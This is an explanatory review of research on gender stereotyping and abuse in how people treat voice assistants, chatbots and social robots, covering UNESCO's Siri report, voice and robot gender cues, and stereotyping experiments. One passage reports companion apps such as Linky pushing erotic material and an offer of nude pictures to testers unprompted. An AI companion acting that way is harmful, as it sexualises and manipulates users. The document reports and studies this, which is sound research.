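# Gender stereotypes and abuse in how people treat virtual assistants, chatbots and social robots

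## What would it mean for sexism and abuse to carry over from people to machines?

People treat voice assistants, chatbots and social robots partly as they treat one another. People greet them, thank them, refer to them as "he" or "she", and sometimes insult them. Since the 1990s, researchers have asked how far people's habits with one another carry over to machines, and whether gender stereotypes and abuse are among them.

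Much of the public argument goes back to a 2017 exchange in which a reporter for the news site Quartz told Siri, Apple's voice assistant, "You're a bitch," and Siri first replied, "I'd blush if I could." Amazon's Alexa answered some insults with "Thanks for the feedback." UNESCO and its partners in a digital-skills coalition later used Siri's reply as the title of a report, EQUALS's *I'd Blush if I Could* (2019). By then Apple had changed the reply to "I don't know how to respond to that", which the report described as just as submissive.

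The reporter insulted Siri as part of a product test. The exchange shows the reply Apple's writers chose, but not how often ordinary users insult Siri or whether they would treat a male voice less harshly. People who cite it usually have one of three larger claims in mind, each of which needs different evidence.

- People judge machines by gender stereotypes, meaning shared beliefs about what men or women are like or should do (that women are warm and men competent, for instance). Someone who trusts a male voice more on car repair is doing this.
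- People abuse machines as they abuse other people, and abuse female ones more.
- The way people treat machines changes the way they treat people. Ramona Vijeyarasa, a law professor at the University of Technology Sydney, makes this claim in *Most AI assistants are feminine and its fuelling dangerous stereotypes and abuse* (2026), arguing that such exchanges teach users that insulting and sexualising "her" is acceptable.

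The first two describe carry-over, in which attitudes and behaviour move from dealings between people to dealings with machines. The last describes spillover, which runs the other way. Any of them could be true without the others. A user might find a female voice less convincing about cars but never be rude to it, and another might swear at every device in the house yet treat colleagues decently.

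### Agents, and whose idea of their gender counts

The general word for these machines is "agent". *Operationalizing Perceptions of Agent Gender* (Seaborn, Steeds and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition under which something is an agent when people interact with it as if it had goals, intentions and motivations of its own. This depends more on the user than on the engineering, so a simple program can be an agent even when a highly autonomous one is not. The agents that matter here are chatbots, which converse in text; voice assistants; virtual characters, which have a body on a screen; and social robots, which have a physical body and interact through speech, gesture or expression. The kind of agent limits what a user can do to it, since a chatbot, for example, has no body to kick.

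An agent has no gender of its own, but designers and experimenters assign one through a name, voice, body, pronoun or label. Users may perceive a different one. The robot Pepper has an ambiguous body, and Seaborn and colleagues suggest that people may see a boy in Japan and a woman in the West. Mooshammer and Etzrodt (2022) point out in *Gender Ambiguity in Voice Based Assistants* that some people regard even female-voiced assistants as neutral or as something else. Companies have added to the ambiguity. In the Quartz test, Siri spoke in a woman's voice but described itself as "genderless like cacti".

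### Abuse of the agent, and requests for abusive text

"Abuse" can also refer to two different behaviors. Directed abuse consists of insults, threats and sexual harassment aimed at the agent itself, such as telling a chatbot that it is useless and keeps making the same mistake. A toxic-content request asks the agent to produce hateful, violent or sexual text. The person asking may feel no hostility toward the agent, as when a user politely asks a chatbot for racist jokes.

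Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, make this distinction and add a category, coercion, which includes "jailbreaks" (prompts meant to make a model drop its safety rules). They count a message as hostile only if the user is speaking in their own voice and to the assistant, which excludes quotations, fiction, role-play and translation requests.

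Software has trouble applying a rule like that. A content filter can flag toxic text but can't distinguish abuse directed at the assistant from a request for the assistant to produce toxic text. A list of hostile phrases catches "you're useless" but misses a polite request for racist jokes. A figure for "abuse of chatbots" may therefore mostly reflect which tool the researchers used. Safety research is also skewed, because most benchmarks test whether a model complies with a harmful request. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (2026) instead examines conversations in which the user is repeatedly abusive while asking for help with something harmless, such as coding or planning.

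Sexual messages are hard to classify. Asking for an erotic story is a request for content, and making a sexual demand of a voice assistant looks like harassment, but the same demand inside a role-play could be either. Any count of sexual harassment against female agents therefore depends on how researchers separate the two.

### Why carry-over seemed likely

The main theoretical reason to expect carry-over is the thesis that computers are social actors. It holds that people apply social rules to machines that show a few human cues, even though they know they are dealing with machines. Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford, presented early experiments on this in a 1992 talk, *Computers Are Social Actors*. He reported that even people experienced with computers judged machines by rules such as "praise of others is more valid than praise of self". *Behavioural Sociology of Humans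 and Machines* (2026) still lists the thesis among the foundations of the field.

*The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) is the fullest early statement and draws on thirty-five studies. Reeves and Nass took a published finding about how people treat each other, replaced one of the people with a computer, and ran the experiment again. They named gender stereotyping as one of the findings researchers could test this way, but their main example was politeness. People evaluate someone more kindly to their face than when answering a third party.

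Twenty-two volunteers, all experienced computer users, individually used a computer that showed only text and buttons. It taught them 20 facts, tested them, and displayed a message saying it had done a great job. Half then evaluated it on the same machine, and half on another machine across the room. The first group rated it more favourably on 20 of 22 adjectives, and their answers varied less. Afterwards, all the volunteers said they were not the kind of person who would be polite to a computer.

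One objection is that the volunteers were being polite to the programmer. Reeves and Nass replied that the people who used two machines assumed one programmer was behind both, so politeness to the programmer should have softened both sets of answers equally. They argued instead that people evolved to respond socially without thinking, because for nearly all of human history anything that behaved socially was a person. People can suppress this response only with effort, and they fail when they are tired or busy. On this view, people can respond socially to a machine without believing that it is human.

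If gender stereotypes are as automatic as manners, a woman's voice should be enough to trigger them, even in people who sincerely believe that computers have no sex. Nass and colleagues tested this in 1997 with computers that spoke in male and female voices.

The rules for how people treat each other include a strong one against insults. If all the rules carry over to machines, restraint should carry over along with prejudice, and machines should get about as much abuse as people do. If machines got much more abuse than people do, that would count against the thesis that all the rules carry over, even if the abuse were full of sexist language.

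The original experiments are also limited by when they were done. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that they typically used single sessions with computers that followed fixed rules. Many of today's chatbots remember their users and adapt to them, and an hour in a 1990s laboratory cannot show whether the automatic response grows or wears off over months of using such a chatbot.

### Why people might treat machines worse

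The rival idea is that people abuse machines because the usual restraints are missing. Someone who insults another person may hurt them, get an insult in return, or lose a friend. Insulting a machine seems to do it no harm, and nobody else finds out. Psychologists call this release of normally restrained behaviour disinhibition. Vijeyarasa reports a similar view from South Korea, where users pushed a chatbot named Luda into sexual role-play and some people online called it a "crime without a victim".

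Reeves and Nass anticipated this point by asking whose feelings a polite user could be sparing, and they took the finding that people are polite to computers as their answer. That seems too quick, because being generous on a questionnaire takes little effort, and the same people might still insult a machine when they were angry or showing off to friends.

Bartneck, Rosalia and colleagues (2005), in *Robot Abuse*, looked for the limits of the thesis in cases of violence by repeating Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment with a robot as the victim. In Milgram's experiment, an experimenter tells participants to give another person what they believe are electric shocks. Economic games also raise doubts about the thesis. Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2024), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, start from earlier work in which people took advantage of cooperative AI agents more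 readily than of cooperative humans.

Both ideas could be true, because people could be ruder to machines than to people in general and still be rudest to the female machines. The table gives invented rates of insults per thousand conversations, on the assumption that people insult women twice as often as men.

| Pattern | Woman | Man | Female agent | Male agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People treat agents exactly as they treat people | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
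| People insult agents more, female ones most | 20 | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| People insult agents more, whatever their gender | 20 | 10 | 60 | 60 |

The female agent receives sixty insults in both of the lower rows, but gender accounts for the whole difference between the agents in one row and makes no difference in the other. In the middle row, whether sexism carries over unchanged also depends on how the gender difference is measured. Female targets get twice as many insults as male ones among both people and agents, so the ratio is the same, but the absolute gap is three times as large among agents.

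### What evidence would show it

Even frequent abuse of female agents proves little about sexism by itself, because much of it may reflect how many assistants have female voices. Mooshammer and Etzrodt cite a count in which around 70 per cent of voice assistants offered only a female voice. If users insulted every assistant at the same rate and spread their conversations evenly across products, at least 70 per cent of the insults would land on female-voiced ones with no sexism involved. Gendered insults don't prove sexism either. A user who calls Siri a bitch has probably noticed the woman's voice, but might have insulted a male-voiced Siri just as often with a different word. Some users are also just annoyed that the assistant misheard them.

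A convincing study would have to vary the agent's gender and hold everything else equal. Comparing two products doesn't do this, because they also differ in accuracy, scripted replies and who chooses to use them. Zeng and colleagues address part of this problem in chat logs by separating a user's first message, sent before the model has replied, from later ones. This helps distinguish the hostility users arrive with from the hostility a reply provokes, but the users of two products may still differ. Randomly assigning people to a male or female version of the same agent makes the two groups alike on average. Even then, two recordings of one script can differ in warmth or apparent age as well as gender, so several voices of each gender are better than one.

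Researchers also need to ask what gender participants perceived. If half of them heard the "female" voice as neutral, a finding of no difference would be little evidence about stereotypes. Seaborn and colleagues found in their review that a third of studies manipulated an agent's gender without measuring how people perceived it. Widder (2022), in *Gender and Robots*, a review of 46 studies of social robots, asks for the same check. Widder also asks for controls for confounding factors, such as experience with technology, and for effect sizes, so that readers can tell a large bias from a trivial one.

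Studies have to measure behaviour as well as ratings. A questionnaire on whether a robot seems warm or competent is a fair test of stereotyped judgement, but it doesn't measure abuse, which is a behaviour. If social responses to machines are automatic and people deny having them, as Reeves and Nass argue, then asking people how they treat machines is also a poor way to find out.

The last requirement is a comparison group that faces human partners, which studies often lack. In the politeness experiment, every volunteer worked with a computer, and the data on human partners came from earlier publications. Such a comparison can show that a rule works in the same direction for computers and people, but not that it is equally strong, as "just like real people" implies. Schechtman and colleagues avoided this problem by having all participants hold the same scripted conversation with a computer,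 while some believed that the partner was a person in the next room. There are now enough studies comparing human and artificial partners to support a systematic review, *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025).

Bazazi and colleagues tested much of this in one experiment. Their 402 participants played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a cooperative partner, although both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Labels presented the partner as a human or an AI bot, and as male, female, non-binary or not identifying with a gender. Participants also predicted what the partner would do, which helps distinguish two motives for the same move. Someone who betrays a partner they expect to cooperate is exploiting them, while someone who betrays because they expect betrayal is showing distrust. This controlled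 design makes the experiment less realistic, since a text label with an icon is a weaker cue than a voice heard at home, and a selfish move in a game is very different from a sexual insult.

None of these comparisons would establish spillover, because they measure only how people treat the agent. To establish it, researchers would have to change how people deal with an agent, for example by having it tolerate insults from one group and object to them from another, and then measure how both groups treat other people.

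## What makes people see an agent as male or female?

Any comparison between a "male" and a "female" agent depends on people seeing the gender that a designer or experimenter assigned. People sometimes also see a gender that nobody assigned. *Robot's Gendering Trouble* (Perugia and Lisy, 2022) mentions research in which people attributed a gender to the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Their own review covers 35 papers from 2005 to 2021, with 3,902 participants. In each paper, researchers presented the same humanoid robot as at least two genders. The papers therefore show which cues researchers expect to convey gender, and to some extent which ones do.

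### The cues

Researchers changed the robot's voice far more often than anything else, in 28 studies. Pitch matters most, and some researchers set it using a rule of thumb from Nass and his co-author Scott Brave that a voice at about 110 hertz (vibrations per second) sounds male and one at about 210 hertz sounds female. Most picked a ready-made "male" or "female" voice from commercial speech software, but two such voices can also differ in accent, loudness and style. Dennler, Kian and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Robot Identity*, tried to avoid these other differences by shifting the pitch of several speakers' voices while changing as little else as possible, then asked 65 people to judge the results.

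Ready-made voices tend to sound clearly male or clearly female, partly because of the recordings used to train them. De Cet, Hope and Torre (2026) point out that two common training collections, LJ Speech and RyanSpeech, contain only the voices of cisgender women and men.

Names come next, in 16 studies, usually as pairs such as John and Joan or Nero and Nera. All but two of those studies also changed the voice, so they can't show the effect of a name alone. Only one study used pronouns. Its experimenters always called the robot Taylor but referred to it as "he" or "she", and Perugia and Lisy cite it as evidence that the tiniest cue is enough to make people see a robot as male or female. In Japanese, the agent's word for "I" can also be a cue, because some first-person pronouns are gendered. Users may also name the agent themselves. According to Robohub's *Should robots be gendered?*, the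 founders of two robot companies deliberately leave their robots unnamed, and know that a workplace has accepted one when the staff name it.

Six studies changed the face to suggest a gender. One gave the female robot pink lips and the male robot grey ones. Others used faces that came with the robot, and the female versions had thinner eyebrows, rosier cheeks and redder lips. The researchers never explain why these features should signal a woman, perhaps because they trusted the manufacturers to have considered it. Two studies changed the hair. Another two, by the same team, changed the body shape in drawings of a robot. The waist was 90 per cent as wide as the hips in the male drawing and 50 per cent as wide in the female one, which also had shoulders 20 per cent narrower than the male's.

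Only three studies used clothing or accessories, mostly obvious ones such as a blue bow tie for the male agent and a pink ribbon for the female one. In one of these studies, the male robot wore a man's hat, the female robot wore pink earmuffs, and a third robot wore no accessories. Participants rated the third robot as more male than the one in the hat. Dennler and colleagues cite other work in which people saw robot bodies as masculine by default. If that holds generally, participants in other experiments may also see a "neutral" robot as male.

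An agent's job also affects which gender people see in it. Dennler and colleagues designed clothes for a robot working as a medical professional or a hotel receptionist and tested them on 93 people, then showed 273 more people videos that combined clothes, voices and jobs. Voice, clothing and job all shifted the gender that viewers saw. Their effects did not simply add up, so a designer who has tested a voice on its own can't be sure how it will come across from a robot in uniform. Dennler and colleagues suspect that this explains some of the contradictions in the literature, where robot gender affects people's reactions in some studies but not others.

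### One robot, two countries

The robot Pepper is the usual example of how much an agent's perceived gender depends on the viewer. People may see it as a boy in Japan and a woman in the West. Seaborn and colleagues take this contrast from Seaborn and Frank's *What Pronouns for Pepper?* (2022), a review of how researchers have gendered the robot. They link it partly to marketing that presented Pepper's gender differently in different countries.

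People in the two places may not have met the same robot, either. MIT Technology Review's *A Japanese Robot Is Learning the American Way* (2015) described a Pepper that greeted customers in Japanese shops with a giggle, a polite bow and a short song. For its American launch, the makers were preparing a version more likely to offer a fist bump and a sarcastic comeback. Manners alone might suggest the opposite pattern, with the giggling robot seen as the girl, so the change of personality doesn't obviously explain the difference. But it does make the comparison harder to interpret. To attribute the difference to culture, researchers would have to show people in both places the same Pepper, with the same manners and introduction.

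### What happens when researchers don't check

For these reasons, it is risky to assume that participants perceived an agent's gender as the experimenter intended, yet many researchers do. Of the studies that Perugia and Lisy reviewed, 19 tested statistically whether participants perceived the assigned gender, three asked participants but ran no statistical test, and 13 did not check.

Seaborn and colleagues found the same problem in a wider literature that includes virtual characters and voice assistants. They were looking for studies that measured how people perceived an agent's gender, and they excluded 54 papers that manipulated gender without measuring how people perceived it. Those papers were 28 per cent of the 191 they assessed for eligibility, which they round up to one-third in their summary. They were about half of the 105 papers that remain when those rejected for other reasons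 are left out.

A gender cue that fails for only some participants can still spoil a study that doesn't check which gender they saw, because it shrinks the measured effect. Suppose people rate any robot they see as female one point warmer than any robot they see as male. If 30 per cent of each group see the wrong gender, the average gap between the groups falls from 1 point to 0.4, which a small experiment could easily miss.

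Such a failure occurred in one study that Perugia and Lisy describe. The experimenters dampened a female voice, and as a result 73 per cent of participants got the robot's gender wrong and 70 per cent gave it a male name. In another study, the male and female versions of a robot differed significantly in rated gender, with averages of 5.50 and 6.07 on what was apparently a seven-point scale. Both averages are on the same side of the midpoint, so participants probably saw both versions as the same gender, one slightly more so than the other.

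Seaborn and colleagues call studies that didn't check whether people perceived the intended gender "of questionable validity". That seems fair for studies with subtle, mixed or neutral cues, but a little harsh for the rest. Of 19 statistical checks, 15 succeeded, and the partial failures all involved neutral robots, mismatched cues or altered voices. A study that named one robot John and gave it an ordinary male voice, and named the other Joan and gave it an ordinary female voice, probably conveyed the intended genders even without a check.

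It is also hard to check whether people see a robot as male or female. Participants who have to choose between the two will choose one, even if the robot seemed to have no gender until they were asked. Some researchers instead ask participants to name the robot, who can then pick a woman's name, a pet's name or something technical. Others measure masculinity and femininity on separate scales, so a robot can score high or low on both. Seaborn and colleagues counted 56 measures in 50 papers, and this variety makes results hard to pool.

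Despite those cautions, Perugia and Lisy's tally of outcomes is still informative. The robot's gender by itself affected 22 of the 132 outcomes the studies measured, or 17 per cent. Chance alone would produce about seven such effects at the usual 5 per cent threshold. None of the 22 was a measure of likability, competence or acceptance. Most were stereotyped judgements, such as how caring a robot seemed or which jobs would suit it, and they came mainly from studies that showed people pictures. That may be because a picture gives people little besides gender to go on, whereas a robot in the room also talks, moves and makes mistakes.

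Matching the robot's gender to the participant's did not help consistently either. It made a difference for 16 outcomes. People responded better to a robot of their own gender on half of these and to a robot of the other gender on the rest. Perugia and Lisy conclude that gendering a robot does more harm than good, since it invites stereotypes without making people like the robot more.

### Assistants that are female by default

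Companies had chosen mostly female voices for their assistants long before much of this research existed. UNESCO's 2019 report described Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant and Microsoft's Cortana as "exclusively female or female by default" (quoted in TechRadar's *Alexa, Siri, and Google Assistant promote sexist attitudes towards women, says UN*). According to MIT Technology Review's *Female voice assistants fuel damaging gender stereotypes, says UN study*, UNESCO was concerned that an assistant with a young woman's voice, always available to check the weather or set a reminder, presents women as docile and eager to please.

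UNESCO blamed the small share of women in the workforce that makes assistants. According to UNESCO figures in UN News' *Are robots sexist?*, women made up 12 per cent of AI researchers and 6 per cent of software developers. EQUALS adds that women were four times less likely than men to know how to program. UNESCO urged companies to stop making assistants female by default, explore "genderless" voices and program assistants to discourage gendered insults. It also wanted more women to get the technical training to build such products.

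The workforce explanation is plausible but incomplete. 9to5Mac's *Female by default* (2019) noted that Siri's default voice was then male in Arabic, French, Dutch and British English. A shortage of women among Apple's engineers can't by itself explain why the default was female in US English but male in British English. The exceptions also show that UNESCO's phrase was too sweeping for Siri, although it fit US English.

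Amazon, Google and Apple denied that their assistants had any gender. Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2021), in *Alexa, Google, Siri*, compared those denials with how users talked. When asked about gender in April 2021, all three assistants replied that they had none. Apple told developers not to call Siri "he" or "she". Amazon's branding guidelines denied Alexa a gender identity but still called the assistant "she", stating that "Alexa isn't a person, but she has a persona".

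Abercrombie and colleagues collected 39,123 user reviews and forum posts and used software to find the pronouns that referred to each assistant. The table gives the main ones as percentages of those pronouns, leaving out singular "they".

| Assistant | Source | She/her | He/him | It |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | Amazon reviews | 70 | 0 | 27 |
| Alexa | Google Play reviews | 77 | 0 | 20 |
| Alexa | Reddit posts | 75 | 0 | 20 |
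| Google Assistant | Google Play reviews | 37 | 6 | 55 |
| Google Assistant | Reddit posts | 11 | 4 | 80 |
| Siri | Reddit posts | 81 | 6 | 11 |

These figures are shares of pronouns rather than people, so a few very talkative fans could raise a figure. Even so, the gap between Google Assistant and the other two is very large. Abercrombie and colleagues list all three as having a female default voice, at least in US English, so voice alone can't explain the gap. The names are a more likely explanation, since Alexa is a common woman's name and Siri is a Scandinavian one, while "Google Assistant" combines a brand name with a job title.

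Human-sounding replies don't explain why people call an assistant "she". Abercrombie and colleagues asked each assistant 100 personal questions, such as whether it had children or a favourite colour. Two researchers judged that 47 per cent of Google Assistant's replies expressed feelings or claimed human activities, compared with 22 per cent of Alexa's and 12 per cent of Siri's. Yet of the three, Google Assistant was the one users most often called "it", and Siri, which mostly gave stock answers, was the one they most often called "she". Vocabulary doesn't explain the pronouns either. Based on how words are typically used, all three assistants' words were slightly closer to female-associated terms than to male ones, but the differences were tiny, and the largest was again Google Assistant's. Three products that differ in many other ways can't prove that the name determines the pronoun, but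 they do show that people still say "she" of an assistant scripted to deny having a gender.

Defaults have changed since UNESCO's report. Until early 2021, Siri's standard voice was female in 17 of 21 languages. In March 2021, Apple announced that users would choose a voice when setting up the device, as UNESCO had recommended. Abercrombie and colleagues describe Google Assistant's default voice as female, but Brookings' *Voice assistants have a gender bias problem* reports that Google assigned each device a voice at random and labelled the options with colours such as "red" and "orange". In the spring of 2021, Alexa still had only a female-sounding voice. In the 2026 UTS article, Vijeyarasa still writes that assistants "almost always default to female", but Apple's change makes Siri at least a partial exception.

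Text chatbots have no voice, but their makers still gender them through names, pictures and descriptions. Abercrombie and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis of these cues in which more than three-quarters of the chatbots presented as female.

### Voices and companions sold as seductive

Older assistants used a voice to deliver a service, but some newer companies sell the voice itself. ElevenLabs offers a library of synthetic voices with ready-made personas, and in 2025 its website prominently featured "seductive" and "sultry" voices, nearly all of them female. The company later offered equal numbers of male and female personas in categories such as "flirty" and "submissive". In *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice*, Ross, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) asked whether equal numbers meant equal treatment.

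They took three female and three male voices from the library's sexualised categories, among them "The Parisian temptress" and "The velvet rogue", and four ordinary presenter-style voices for comparison. Each sexualised voice read ElevenLabs' flirtatious script and excerpts from a version of the Rainbow Passage, a bland text that speech researchers often use. The 120 listeners all lived in the United States or Canada, and many were attracted to their own gender. Each listener heard 30 clips and picked the three most fitting adjectives for each clip from a list of 36.

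With the flirtatious script, sexualised adjectives such as "seductive" and "sensual" made up 57 per cent of the choices for the female voices and 46 per cent for the male ones. When the same voices read the neutral text, the share fell by about a third for the female voices, to 36 per cent, and by well over half for the male ones, to 18 per cent. Two of the three male voices went from "seductive" and "creepy" to "confident" and "serious", while two of the three female voices stayed "seductive", "sensual" and "intimate" with both scripts. Across the whole experiment, listeners gave male voices more dominant and positive adjectives and female voices more submissive and sexualised ones, but gave both about the same number of negative adjectives.

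This result doesn't prove that listeners sexualise women's voices more than men's, because the female and male voices differed in more than gender. The prompts for all three sexualised female voices asked for a "breathy" sound, while the men's prompts used words like "smooth". Ross and colleagues suggest that breathiness and sighs may have carried the sexual impression over into the neutral text. Pitch also differed unexpectedly. The sexualised male voices averaged about 70 hertz, far below the 111 hertz of the ordinary male voices, but the sexualised female voices were only slightly lower than the ordinary female ones. With three voices of each gender, one or two extreme performances could also shift the averages a good deal.

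The result is stronger evidence about the product. ElevenLabs' seductive male voices could still pass for ordinary narrators when the script changed, but the female ones mostly could not. Some listeners disliked the performance and heard a male fantasy in it, including one who called a voice "a teenage boy's idea of what sounds sexy". With the flirtatious script, men attracted only to women chose more sexualised and fewer negative adjectives for the female voices than the other groups did.

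Companion apps build the whole product around a persona, an invented friend or partner for users to chat with. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of several such apps, records 55 instances of stereotyping or erotic content. Linky accounted for 33, Paradot for 13 and HiWaifu for 3. Linky also produced three-quarters of the erotic and objectifying material, most of it about women. Testers received some of this material, including an offer of nude pictures, through push notifications and the list of suggested chats, and they could not always tell whether a person or the AI had written it.

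The differences between apps suggest that such content is largely the maker's choice and that companion apps don't have to contain it. But the evaluation can't show whether female characters are treated worse than male ones, because the testers registered as men and asked to chat with women. A woman who signed up for a boyfriend might have found just as much erotica, with men as its objects.

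## Do people apply gender stereotypes when they judge an agent?

People might notice that a computer has a woman's voice and still judge it only on what it says. To test this, researchers ask people to rate agents that differ in gender and as little else as possible. Many of the ratings cover two groups of traits that psychologists use to describe gender stereotypes. "Agency" means being assertive, decisive and self-reliant, which people traditionally associate with men. "Communion" means being kind, warm and sensitive to others, which they associate with women. Participants also rate how competent, likeable or trustworthy the agent seems, or which jobs would suit it.

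### The two founding experiments

In an experiment by Nass, Moon and Green (1997), 40 people used computers that spoke, and only the voice suggested a gender. A computer taught them some facts and tested them, and they then rated it on traits such as competence and friendliness. The researchers looked for three gender stereotypes and found all three. Nass and Reeves had already summarised their work on computer voices in a research report, which Stanford News quoted in 1995. According to the report, people found female-voiced computers more nurturing but less effective as evaluators, and better at teaching love and relationships but worse at teaching technical subjects.

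Nobody misled the participants about where the voices came from, so they had no reason to imagine a woman inside the computer. According to Nass's later book, *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*, men and women alike stereotyped the computers. Afterwards they all said that it would be ludicrous to give a computer a gender and denied holding gender stereotypes. The volunteers in the politeness experiment had made similar denials.

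Forty people is a small sample, though. If half of them heard each voice, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, which is large for social psychology. An experiment this small tends to overestimate any effect it finds, because a smaller estimate would not have been statistically significant. The experiment is therefore better evidence that voice stereotyping can happen than of how strong it is.

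In 2012, Friederike Eyssel and Frank Hegel of the University of Bielefeld tested whether people apply gender stereotypes to robots. They showed pictures of robot heads to 60 students, half of them women, and asked how far each of 24 traits applied. Pacific Standard's *Sex Stereotypes and the Single Robot* reports that the "feminine" head had longer hair and slightly curved lips, and the "masculine" one had shorter hair and straight lips. People usually describe this as an experiment on hair length, although the lips also differed.

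The students saw the short-haired robot as more agentic and the long-haired one as more communal, according to the abstract quoted in Mind Hacks' *sexism affects robots* (2012). They also thought the short-haired robot was better suited to stereotypically male tasks, such as repairing equipment or guarding a house, and the long-haired one to housework and care. The lips complicate this result a little, because a slight curve can look like a smile, which might make a robot seem warmer whatever its gender, though it's harder to see why a smile would make it seem less suited to repairs.

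### Which gender for which task

Neither experiment suggests that people prefer one gender of agent for every task. *Gender and Task Alignment Influences the Credibility of Feminine but Not Masculine AI* (Videira and DeAndrea, 2026) tested this directly. Participants judged the competence, trustworthiness and goodwill of female- or male-appearing AI assistants that performed a stereotypically feminine or masculine task. They did not prefer female assistants overall. They rated very feminine assistants the most credible of all on feminine tasks and the least credible on masculine ones. The credibility of masculine assistants did not depend on the task.

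If that holds up, making an assistant more feminine is a risk for a company because the effect depends on what customers use it for, and a masculine assistant is the safer choice. But the result is based on how feminine each participant thought the assistant was. This avoids assuming that everybody perceived the assigned gender. However, researchers can randomly assign a female assistant but not how feminine it seems, and the people who see it as very feminine may already be the ones who think most in terms of gender.

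With robots, the asymmetry is reversed. In *Gender role stereotypes at work in humanoid robots*, Parlangeli, Palmitesta and colleagues (2022) asked 240 Italians to what extent eight jobs should be done by a man or by a woman. The jobs included mowing the lawn, working as a bodyguard, preparing meals and staying at home with a sick child. Each participant then saw one male and one female robot from a set of eight and rated how well each would do the same jobs. For each point more feminine that participants considered a job, their ratings of male robots fell by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, while their ratings of female robots rose by only 0.17 points. Participants applied the stereotypes to male robots however human the robots looked, but to female robots only if they looked very human.

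Parlangeli and colleagues conclude that people see robots as essentially male, so a robot has to look very much like a woman before they apply female stereotypes to it. This may be right, but only one of the study's four female robots, an android called Nadine, looked very human, while the other three looked fairly machine-like. The claim about female robots therefore depends heavily on how people reacted to Nadine.

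*The Influence of Gendered Physical Attributes and Personality Traits on Robot Perception* (Grassini, Guidi and Parlangeli, 2026) reports a similar asymmetry in a preregistered experiment. Each of the 314 participants saw a picture of either a masculine or a feminine robot and rated its suitability for ten tasks on a seven-point scale. On masculine tasks, such as repairing a bike or steering a car, the masculine robot averaged 4.78 and the feminine one 4.29. On feminine tasks, such as caring for a child or providing therapy, both averaged 4.06.

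Some participants also read a description of the robot's personality, which had a similar effect. They considered a robot described as decisive and self-confident better suited to masculine tasks than one described as warm and helpful, but no less suited to feminine tasks.

People's views about robots in general may explain part of this. Participants thought both kinds of robot were better suited to masculine tasks, perhaps because most of those tasks involve handling machinery, while the feminine tasks involve looking after people. This general view and the gender stereotype favour the same tasks for a masculine robot, but they favour different tasks for a feminine one and may largely cancel out. Male robots could then appear to attract more stereotyping even if the stereotypes about both genders were equally strong. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a robot that people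 really saw as neither male nor female, and tasks matched for how mechanical they are. Grassini and colleagues themselves suggest matching the tasks, for example by including feminine tasks that are mechanical.

The pictures differed in more than gender. The masculine robot had broad shoulders and the feminine one had pink details. Broad shoulders suggest strength, which is useful in a robot that guards a house, so some of the apparent stereotyping may have been a judgement about strength.

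### When the agent has no gender at all

Pinelli, Sarda and Bry (2023), in *How Can I Help You*, asked French-speaking participants which gender would best suit an agent helping a customer on a banking or shopping website. They described the agent only as "a computer program capable of conducting a conversation". Some situations were stereotypically male, such as seeking advice about saving money, and others were stereotypically female, such as looking for a beauty product.

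Participants answered on a scale from 1 (male) to 5 (female). In the first study, 102 people rated all nine situations, and their ratings averaged 2.67 for the male situations and 3.42 for the female ones. In the second study, 271 people rated one situation each, and the averages were 2.84 and 3.23. The gap was about half as large, perhaps because participants couldn't compare situations, such as a bank and a beauty shop. The second study also specified the customer's gender, which made no difference to the ratings. Participants therefore don't seem to have matched the agent's gender to the customer's, although only 69 per cent correctly recalled the customer's gender.

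Participants' preferences matched only part of the stereotype. In both studies, they wanted a slightly more competent agent in the male situations than in the female ones (4.62 versus 4.46 on a five-point scale), but they did not consistently want a warmer agent in the female situations.

Pinelli and colleagues also measured two kinds of sexism. Hostile sexism is an openly negative attitude to women, which their questionnaire measured with statements such as that women seek power by controlling men. Benevolent sexism is flattering but patronising, as in the belief that many women have a purity that men lack. People who scored higher on hostile sexism matched the agent's gender to the situation more closely, while benevolent sexism made no difference. The second study estimated that someone one standard deviation above the average in hostile sexism would place the male and female situations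 about 0.5 points apart, compared with only about 0.1 for someone one standard deviation below the average.

It isn't clear what this result measures. Participants answered from the customer's point of view, so some may have been reporting what they thought other people expected. The link with hostile sexism suggests that their own attitudes also affected their answers. Pinelli and colleagues offer several explanations for why only hostile sexism mattered, including that people are less restrained online. But they also cite an earlier experiment on robot body shape in which benevolent sexism had a marginal effect on ratings of agency and hostile sexism had none. The evidence that hostile sexism affects how people judge agents is therefore still tentative.

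### Studies that found little or nothing

Jones and Zellou updated the 1997 experiment in *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor* (2024). They had 85 American students take two lessons from an app called TutorBot, one on love and relationships and one on computers and technology. Each student heard a female synthetic voice on one topic and a male one on the other, then took a memory test and rated the tutor's competence, knowledge, helpfulness and likeability. The voice's gender had no significant effect on the test scores or any of the ratings for either topic.

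The same students did react to accents. Those who heard voices with a Spanish accent rated the tutor as less competent, less knowledgeable and less helpful than those who heard American voices, although both groups remembered the facts about equally well. So the ratings were sensitive enough to pick up a bias. That bias may not have been purely social, however, because a Spanish synthetic voice reading English might sound like worse software.

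The result for gender also doesn't firmly establish that there was no effect. Students rated the female voice as relatively more competent on love and relationships, in line with the old stereotype, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in nine (p = 0.11). The students could read every fact on the screen while they heard it, which probably made the voice matter less.

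Neuteboom and de Graaf (2021), in *Cobbler Stick With Your Reads*, found that a robot's task affected how people judged it, but its gender did not. They showed 89 people a picture of the robot Pepper, either with a blue tie and the name Alexander or with a pink scarf and the name Alexandra. A short text described the robot's work in a hospital, which was either analytical (studying medical data to help doctors plan treatment) or social (giving patients emotional support).

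In Neuteboom and de Graaf's study, people trusted the robot's abilities more when it did the analytical job, by about half a standard deviation, and also thought it more competent, whether it was called Alexander or Alexandra. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a real effect of gender. Trust in the two robots differed by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which would take around 500 people to detect reliably. But the average ratings don't look stereotypical, since participants rated Alexander as slightly warmer than Alexandra and more competent at emotional support.

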